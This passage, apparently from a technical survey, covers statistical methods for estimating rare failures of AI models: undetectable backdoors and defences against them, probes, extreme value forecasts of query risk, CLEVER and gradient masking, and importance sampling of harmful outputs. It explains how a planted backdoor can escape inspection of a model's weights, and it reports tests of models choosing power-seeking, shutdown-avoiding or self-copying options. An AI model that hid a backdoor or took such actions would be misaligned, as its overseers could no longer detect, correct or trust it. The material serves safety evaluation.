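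This limits what robustness certificates can show. Suppose an efficient procedure inspects a network's weights and certifies that small changes to an input never alter the answer. If it certifies honestly trained robust networks, it must certify backdoored ones about as often, even though every input to a backdoored network has a nearby version that gets the wrong answer. The argument is the same as for the untested prompt, except that the failing input is missed because no feasible computation can find it, rather than because the tester didn't try it.

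The 2022 construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to any training procedure followed by obfuscation, a step that rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The kind of obfuscation this requires is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an intermediate result for language models, in which an inspector with the weights can't feasibly trigger the backdoor but might still notice that something is there.

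*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how a trainer can plant a backdoor in a deep network under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer plants a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for any input x. Someone who knows z could use it to make a forbidden input pass for a permitted one.

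When the compression is strong, the weights of the backdoored and honest networks have almost the same distribution, so nobody could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The honest networks also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them, whereas the dishonest trainer knows where one set is. The honest network's true worst case is therefore no better, and the backdoor changes only who can exploit it. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions: people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own theorem doesn't cover typical language models, which learn their first layer.

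*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these constructions need more than bad training data. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, by marking some inputs as triggers. The training procedure must then learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

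Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem. The result helps a defender who already has examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but doesn't help a tester find the first one. Kaneko states that it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists.

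### Assuming structure and restricting the model

The impossibility proofs assume that the system could be almost any function. A tester who can rule out most functions in advance, for instance with a known Lipschitz constant, may be able to certify the system.

Sometimes the correct answers have a structure that the user can exploit. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts with a program that should add two numbers, with wraparound at some limit, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To get x + y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. About 61% of the time, all three answers are right, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the majority answer. A backdoor on the pair (x, y) no longer matters, because the user almost never asks about that pair.

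The same idea removes backdoors from a model without detecting them, using black-box access, if the correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Talwar also uses it to evaluate models that may have seen the test set. We know of no such function for whether an answer to a prompt is harmful.

A cruder defence from the 2022 paper runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. This neutralises a backdoor that works through small changes to the input if the noise is larger than those changes. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and one targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around it, so that the average is also wrong.

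Restricting the model to a known class of functions helps if its answers to other inputs reveal what its answer to a suspicious input should have been. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker picks a function from the class, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and replaces the function with another from the class that differs at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

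The defender can learn from random examples of the function's behaviour, predict the answer to the given input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defence almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rare backdoors are easier to defend against because the random examples seldom include inputs they affect.

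Both conditions are restrictive. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which. The result also does not account for computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of polynomial-size circuits, which is the natural comparison for large networks. Small decision trees are an exception when inputs are uniformly distributed, since a defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree once. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* likewise finds that some restrictions on a language model's attention and decoding make certification tractable, while others leave it hard.

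### Estimating risk with a probe

White-box access gives the tester a different kind of evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary query access did not. This shows that access can help, though the training data may explain some or all of the first team's success.

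Srivastava gives a statistical version. A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. Let α₀ be the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone and α₁ the share of triggers that it catches. Its quality is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses at random. The theorem states that the tester can estimate the average deployment loss to within ε_R, except with probability η, given

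(18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from testing. With α₀ = α₁ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this is about 1.5 million of each. A probe with a quality of 0.2 instead of 0.8 would need 16 times as many, and halving the permitted error multiplies the number by four.

The first part of the method estimates how common triggers are in deployment, and it works as stated. If the probe flags a fraction q of deployment inputs, the estimate is

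(q − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

For example, if a 90%-accurate probe flags 18% of inputs, the estimated share of triggers is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%. Estimating this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 29,000 deployment samples.

The second part, which estimates the losses on triggers and on other inputs, contains an error. The flagged group mixes real triggers with false alarms, and Srivastava's formula for separating them omits the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, although the proof includes them. Suppose triggers make up 10% of both samples, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and the probe is 90% accurate. The true average loss is 10%, but the formula converges to 1.2% as the tester collects more samples. Weighting each group's average loss by the group's size corrects the error. The tester also needs enough triggers in the test sample to measure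 their loss, and the theorem's sample size does not account for this. If triggers have probability one in a million in testing, 1.5 million test samples will contain about one or two.

The method also requires a probe of known accuracy. Suppose the tester believes α₀ is 90% when it is 89%, and the system has no triggers at all. The probe flags 11% of inputs, and the tester concludes that 1.25% are triggers. More samples don't reduce this error. Measuring α₁ is as hard as measuring a judge's miss rate, because it requires confirmed triggers that resemble the hidden ones.

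Finally, the deployment samples have to come from actual use or something very close to it. A tester who could also judge the system's outputs on those samples would not need a probe, because averaging about 18,400 observed losses gives the deployment loss to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The probe is useful when the tester can record a model's internal state in deployment but can't judge its outputs.

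## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

A tester who only counts failures in N samples learns little about events much rarer than one in N. Severity scores contain more information than pass/fail verdicts because they show how close the worst answers came to failure and how quickly higher scores become rarer. Extreme value theory uses this information to estimate scores higher than any in the sample, much as hydrologists estimate floods higher than any on record. The tester has to assume that the pattern in the tail of the sample continues beyond the highest observed score.

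### Three shapes for the highest score

Suppose a tester draws n independent scores, and F(y) is the chance that a single score is at most y. The maximum of the n scores is then at most y with probability F(y)^n. The maximum usually increases with n, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting one number and dividing by another, both depending on n, and study whether the distribution of the result converges. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution that is not a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull.

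There are so few possibilities because the highest of a million scores is also the highest of a thousand block maxima, each from a thousand scores. Once maxima have settled into a shape G, the highest of m draws from G must therefore have the same shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale. For every m there must be numbers a and b with

G(ay + b)^m = G(y),

and only the three families satisfy this. The tail of the original scores determines which one applies.

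| Tail of the scores | Family | Shape ξ | Effect on the typical maximum of ten times as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: P(score > y) = e^(−y) | Gumbel | 0 | Adds 2.3 |
| Power law: P(score > y) = 1/y² | Fréchet | 0.5 | Multiplies it by 3.2 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Reverse Weibull | −1 | Cuts its distance from 1 by a factor of ten |

Suppose we take the maximum of n independent draws from an exponential distribution with rate 1 and subtract log n. The result is at most y with probability (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n. As n grows, this tends to exp(−e^(−y)), which is the Gumbel distribution function.

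Some scores have no such limiting distribution. The theory needs a score that varies more or less continuously near the top. If a judge marks answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the highest mark in a large sample is almost always the highest the system can get, so there is nothing to extrapolate. The same is true of pass-or-fail verdicts.

### Scores above a threshold

Keeping only the maximum throws away the second-highest score and all the others near it. The usual method, called peaks over threshold, uses every score above some high level u. The amount by which such a score exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

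P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. This follows from the result about maxima. Let S(y) be the small chance that one score exceeds y. Then the maximum of n scores stays below y with probability (1 − S(y))^n, or about exp(−nS(y)). If that is a Gumbel distribution, S(y) must fall exponentially, so S(u + y)/S(u) is e^(−y/σ). The other two families give the other values of ξ.

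σ sets the scale of the tail, and the shape parameter ξ sets how fast it thins out. When ξ is zero, each tenfold fall in probability raises the level by the same amount, 2.3σ. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit, and each tenfold fall raises the level by more than the one before. When ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum at u + σ/|ξ|, which would be an estimate of the worst case. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that the average score in the tail is finite only if ξ is below 1.

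*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares the generalized Pareto result to the central limit theorem, since both hold under weak conditions. The same paper points out that tail estimates use only a small part of the sample. If k of N scores exceed u, the level that a new score exceeds with probability q is approximately

u + (σ/ξ)((k/(Nq))^ξ − 1).

Suppose 150 of 3,000 scores exceed u, and the tester wants the level that one score in a million exceeds. The ratio k/(Nq) is then 50,000. If the estimate of ξ is zero, the estimated level is 10.8σ above u. But the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.08, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.16 to 0.16. At those two values, the level is 5.1σ and 29σ above u. Uncertainty about σ would widen the range further.

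Lowering the threshold provides more scores and so reduces the standard error, but it can add bias because the generalized Pareto formula may not describe the tail that far down. Analysts therefore often estimate ξ at many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

### How easily the shape misleads

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ reveals differences between language models that simpler statistics miss. Four open-weight models (3 to 12 billion parameters) each completed 30,000 text openings from a public benchmark, and a classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Checks that Zhou had fixed before the main runs caught three false results.

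In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.01. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold per model, or about 31,400 prompts each if the threshold is the top 5%.

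The scale of the scores caused another error. Estimates of ξ from the top 5% of scores lay between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models, which would mean a heavy tail with no upper limit, even though the scores cannot exceed 1. With the top 1%, one model's estimate fell to −1.01 because its most toxic completions clustered just below 1. Zhou then replaced each score s by log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The estimates moved to between −0.18 and 0, so the apparent heavy tails had come from the scale.

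Even on the new scale, two of the models seemed to differ clearly when Zhou used the top 3% of scores. But no pair differed clearly at any of the other four thresholds, and one model's ξ changed too much between nearby thresholds for the result to count. An analyst who had tried only the top 3% would have missed both problems.

Zhou also scored the completions by their improbability under another language model. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at all three thresholds tried. The approximation can be poor at any threshold the data can reach, even if the theorem's conditions are weak.

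### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory and m evaluation queries to forecast the highest query risk among n deployment queries from the same distribution, where n is much larger than m.

The developer first estimates the query risk p of every evaluation query, which gives a continuous score where a single answer would give only a pass or a fail. The developer then converts each risk to

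ψ = −log(−log p).

This keeps the queries in the same order but maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so any forecast on the new scale converts back to a valid probability.

Next comes the main assumption, that ψ has a tail of the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b, for high scores. The developer fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. The line reaches log(1/n) at

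ψ = −(log n + b)/a,

where the paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round. Converting this ψ back to a probability gives the forecast for n queries.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have a risk of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% a risk of at least 10^-4. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. A straight line in ψ means that −log p falls by this same factor each time the share of queries shrinks tenfold.

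| Share of queries at or above this risk | −log p | Query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 1.7%. It depends heavily on the transform, since fitting a straight line to log p instead would multiply the risk by 100 in every row and forecast a risk of 100% in the last.

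The Gumbel assumption fixes ξ at zero, and Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy. In language model training, the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so the highest risk found might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that ξ is zero for any particular behaviour.

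Small departures of ξ from zero would change the forecast considerably. If the top two rows stay the same, the risk in the last row becomes 17% for ξ = 0.2 and 0.2% for ξ = −0.2. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, since the large-sample formula for the standard error of ξ gives about 0.3 for k = 10.

### How the forecasts performed

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 of these queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

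Measuring query risk by repeated sampling would have required too much computation at this scale, so most of the experiments used proxies. One was the probability that the model would answer with a particular sentence giving the key fact. Another was the probability of the crucial word in that sentence, given the words before it. Calculating these probabilities doesn't require sampling any answers. But the probability of one exact sentence can be far below the probability of a useful answer, because the model could give the same information in many other words.

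Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ scores and uses the curve's tail to estimate the extremes. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
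| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% risk | 1.0 | 4.1 |

In the misuse tests, 72% of forecasts of the highest query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

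For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3. The method always fits its line to the ten highest scores, which are the top 10% of a set of 100 but the top 1% of a set of 1,000, so the larger set places the line further into the tail. The choice of evaluation queries also mattered. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of the share of risky queries over many evaluation sets, the error halved, but a developer normally has only one set.

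For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is the more dangerous error. The fitted line underestimated the highest query risk in 34% of misuse forecasts, against 72% for the baseline. The baseline tends to miss high risks because it assumes a bell curve, whose tail falls faster than an exponential. Someone who knew the exact quantile would underestimate about 63% of the time, because the highest of n queries exceeds the top 1/n quantile with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This is more than the half that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. The rate of 34% therefore suggests that the fitted line is usually too high, which is the safer error.

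The forecast also omits random variation in which queries the deployment receives. Even if the line in the worked example is exactly right, the highest risk among 100,000 queries has a 90% chance of lying between 0.7% and 9%. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals and list them as future work. The usual error formula for a fitted line would give intervals that are too narrow, because it treats the ten highest scores as independent when they are ranked values from one sample.

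For misaligned actions, the "queries" were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as a legal or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and the risk was its probability of choosing the misaligned option. The errors were much smaller than for misuse. On questions where no evaluation prompt had pushed the risk above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Those are the questions a developer would need a forecast for. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods performed about equally well. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does on open-ended tasks.

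A smaller experiment did not use the fixed sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 or 500 answers to each of up to 10,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues counted how many answers contained the crucial word. Their forecasts of the highest risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk would stay the same as in the evaluation set. When the risk crossed 50% only in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

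*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-crafted proxies with direct estimates of query risk that take less compute. The researchers paraphrased 309 harmful requests 25 times each, put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in an evaluation set, and forecast the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the probability that n new queries all have a risk of at most τ is F(τ)^n. The forecasts matched the observed risks well. But the test involved little extrapolation, because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and few new kinds of query, because almost every original request had paraphrases in both sets.

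### A kind of query the sample misses

Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that the model answers harmfully 90% of the time. It could be a request in a language that the safety training neglected. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries contains none of them with probability

(1 − 1/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 98%.

A deployment of 100,000 queries includes at least one such query with probability 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 86%. If the other queries follow the worked example, the developer forecasts a highest risk of 1.7%, but the true highest risk is at least 90% in most deployments.

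A better fit or an uncertainty interval would not help, because the ten highest scores would be the same if the dangerous type did not exist. The scores could lie perfectly on the line, and the estimate of ξ could be stable at every threshold. The extreme value theorem may still hold for the full distribution, but the tail it describes begins beyond the point where the rare type accounts for most of the scores. A sample would need about half a million queries to include ten of that type on average.

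This is a milder form of the impossibility argument about the untested prompt. Extreme value theory avoids that argument by assuming that risky queries differ from ordinary ones only in degree. The misuse experiments made this assumption easier to satisfy, because a single model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions. Real traffic mixes many kinds of users, languages and tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, but each tenfold increase in queries also brings in types of query that were too rare to appear in the evaluation set.

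Their forecasts may be more reliable for choosing between options. In one test, a developer with a fixed budget had to decide whether to generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An error that raises both forecasts equally does not affect the choice.

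### CLEVER and the missing gradients

An older method tried to extrapolate to a true worst case. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked how far someone must alter an image before a classifier changes its answer. Let g be the margin by which the chosen label beats a rival label, and let L be the steepest slope of that margin anywhere near the image. No change smaller than g/L can make the rival win. If the margin is 3 and the steepest slope is 10, every change smaller than 0.3 is safe.

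L is a Lipschitz constant for the area near the image, so the highest slope found by sampling is only a lower bound on it. Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate L from samples. Their method, CLEVER, measures the slope at 1,024 random points near the image, records the highest, and repeats this 500 times. Slopes near the image have a finite maximum, so CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate of L. The score is g divided by this estimate, capped at a preset maximum.

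Attacks can show that a score is too high. If an attacker changes the answer with an alteration of size 0.2, a score of 0.3 cannot be a valid lower bound on the alteration needed. Weng and colleagues compared scores with attacks on three large image classifiers, using a strong attack that aimed for the label the classifier considered least likely. The score was too high for 4% of images on two of the classifiers and for 25% on the third, although usually by a small amount. The true shares could be higher, because the attack may not have found the smallest alteration. These errors occurred even though the reverse Weibull distribution had passed a goodness-of-fit test on nearly all the images.

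*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER's error can be as large as its scoring rule permits. Rounding every pixel value to one of 256 levels before it reaches a fragile classifier barely changes how well the classifier works, but it makes the output flat around almost every input. CLEVER then samples only flat points, estimates a maximum slope of zero and gives the highest possible score, even though an attacker can still change the classifier's answer by moving pixels to a different level.

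CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of the region around the image, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them. The steep points are then a hidden population, like the rare query type. Designers of defences sometimes flatten slopes in this way, which researchers call gradient masking, and rounding errors can cause it by accident. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't establish one.

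*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER measures slopes before the final step that tends to saturate, and samples widely enough to get outside most areas where slopes are masked. The paper also extended the method to classifiers that round or compress their inputs. These changes help a tester who knows what might be hiding the slopes, and Goodfellow had accepted that such a tester could get reasonable estimates. But a tester who doesn't know cannot use the score to tell a robust classifier from one with masked slopes.

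### Finite limits for very rare errors

Extreme conformal prediction, a method from 2025, uses extreme value theory to set limits at error rates so low that ordinary split conformal prediction would give an infinite limit. It starts with a predictor trained for extreme outcomes, then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest calibration scores and calculates the limit from the fitted tail.

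The limit is now finite, but its coverage depends on the fit, whereas ordinary conformal coverage holds for any distribution. Suppose a developer has 999 calibration prompts and a target error rate of 0.01%, and an unusual type of prompt makes up 0.02% of traffic and always scores above the fitted limit. The true error rate is then at least 0.02%, twice the target, and there is an 82% chance that the calibration set contains no prompts of this type. The infinite limit from ordinary conformal prediction would have covered these prompts, although it would have been useless in practice.

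Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, use extreme value theory to estimate how often a predictive model makes very large errors. They object to validating models by average error because it can hide these errors. A model that is always wrong by 1 unit has the same mean absolute error as one that is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and wrong by 1,000 units once. They report robust estimates of the probability of catastrophic errors on synthetic and real data. Prediction errors suit the theory better than pass-or-fail results because they vary continuously, but the estimates still assume that errors larger than any observed follow the fitted tail.

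### Guarantees that survive extrapolation

The extreme value theorems describe the limit as the sample size and the threshold grow without bound. They don't give the sample size needed for a given accuracy, and for some distributions the approximation is accurate only at sample sizes far too large to be practical. The 1.7% forecast is therefore an estimate with no proven confidence level.

Without any assumption about the tail, the usual bound for a sample maximum still certifies, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of queries are riskier than the riskiest of the 1,000 evaluation queries. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, about 300 could exceed that maximum, and their risk could be anything up to 100%.

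A tester who accepts an assumption about the shape of the tail can certify something in between. Suppose that on the ψ scale, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls at a constant or increasing rate as the score rises. Beyond any two points on the true tail, the tail then lies on or below the straight line through them. The tester picks two risk levels before testing, 10^-9 and 10^-6. Of 1,000 queries, 100 exceed the lower level and 10 exceed the higher one, matching the averages in the worked example.

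Clopper–Pearson limits then show, with 95% confidence that both hold, that at least 8.2% of all queries exceed the lower level and at most 1.83% exceed the higher one. If the assumption holds, the tester can extend the line through these two limits to certify that at most one query in 100,000 has a risk above 16%. This bound is about ten times the forecast of 1.7%, mostly because the certificate allows for sampling error.

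The rare query type breaks the assumption, because the share of queries above a given risk falls to one in 50,000 and stays there until the risk reaches 90%. To rule out such a plateau, the tester would have to sample enough queries to observe that part of the tail. If the tester sampled about 300,000 queries and found none above 16%, that would certify the same limit at 95% confidence without any assumption about the tail.

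## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A tester can't measure a failure that occurs once in a billion prompts by waiting for it to appear, and extrapolating from milder cases requires an assumption about the tail. The tester can instead choose inputs that fail more often and correct for that choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) brought this problem to language models. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of prompts and an exact rule for what counts as a failure, the task is to estimate the failure probability with so few runs that direct sampling would almost certainly find no failures.

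### Importance sampling

Suppose a system accepts a million equally likely prompts and fails on ten of them, so its failure probability is one in 100,000. Then 10,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure. Now suppose the tester has a list of 1,000 suspicious prompts that includes all ten failing ones. The tester draws 99% of the tests from the list and 1% from the full million. Statisticians call this distribution the proposal.

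Each listed prompt now has a probability of about 0.00099 per test instead of 0.000001. To correct for this, the tester counts each failure as 0.000001/0.00099, or about 0.00101 of a failure. The 10,000 tests produce about 99 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 99 × 0.00101/10,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about ten million tests to reach the same precision.

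In general, let p(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal, and let f(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from N samples of the proposal is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

As long as the proposal can produce every failing input, this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated runs equals the true failure probability. The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their original probabilities. A single sample would then give the exact failure probability, but building this proposal requires already knowing that probability.

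### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton experimented on small language models with one, two and four layers. The prompts were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. A failure meant the model chose one particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about 65,000 runs per estimate.

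Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first measures how much each possible token in the prompt tends to raise the target's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often. The second takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score. The walk can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

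Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model would produce a target token without searching for prompts that trigger it. Its main version records the model's final internal activations and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

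Wu and Hilton measured average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into typical factors by which an estimate was wrong.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 4.4 | 7.5 |
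| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Errors in practice would probably be larger, because each method's estimates were adjusted before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a real tester wouldn't know. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling because the two parts of the activations are not really independent.

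Wu and Hilton still favour research on activation extrapolation because it could help developers train models to fail less often. In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them, so the method depends on finding such inputs. The developer could instead train the model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate is zero until a failing input is found. Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without a failing input, so it might let a developer reduce failures that no search has found.

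One example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No feasible search can find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 1 in 2^256. The weakness of assuming randomness is that the estimate would be the same even if somebody had altered the model to also output that code for one secret input.

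### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

The models in those experiments always gave the same output to the same prompt, so only the choice of prompt was random. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and estimated its query risk. They began by sending 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training, and used a classifier trained for the purpose to judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

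| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model generated the single answer by always choosing the most likely next token, but it sampled the 10,000 answers at random, so part of the difference may come from how the answers were generated. False alarms also matter much more with 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The judge seems to have done better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even if every flagged answer from Olmo were a mistake, 17.9% would correspond to only about one false alarm in 50,000 answers.

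To estimate query risk with fewer answers, they sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They correct for the change by weighting each answer by a product of ratios, one per token, of the token's probability under the original model to its probability under the model they sample from. The two models have to stay close because these ratios compound. If the sampling model makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the original does, the answer gets a weight of about 38,000. They therefore blend the altered model with the original and choose the settings that should keep the estimates most stable.

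The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. It also worked on 40 harmless but leading questions that pushed two of the models towards flattering the user or making up facts. The savings there were greatest for the rarest behaviour. But the main comparison left out requests for which none of 10,000 directly sampled answers was harmful, so it could not test estimates far below one in 10,000.

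Many of the estimates are far lower. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated risk for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. Angell and colleagues used 25 paraphrases for nearly every request. These were ordinary rewordings, not jailbreaks, but they often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. The riskiest paraphrase of the request about gender had an estimated risk of 0.15%. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, paraphrasing raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

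Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so the researchers checked some of the results with fresh answers. They directly sampled 100 answers to each of 100 original requests and to the riskiest paraphrase of each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% for the original wording to 61% for the paraphrase with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4. A certificate for one wording therefore gives very little assurance when the next user words the same request differently.

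This sensitivity also affects how to interpret their forecast of the highest risk among unseen queries. Their description implies that they split the paraphrases individually. If so, nearly every request appeared on both sides of the split, and the test covered new wordings of familiar requests. Testing the forecast on new requests would have required keeping all 25 paraphrases of each request on the same side.

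### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting methods reach a rare failure through a series of less rare events. If s is the severity of a random input, and the levels rise from 1 to 4, then

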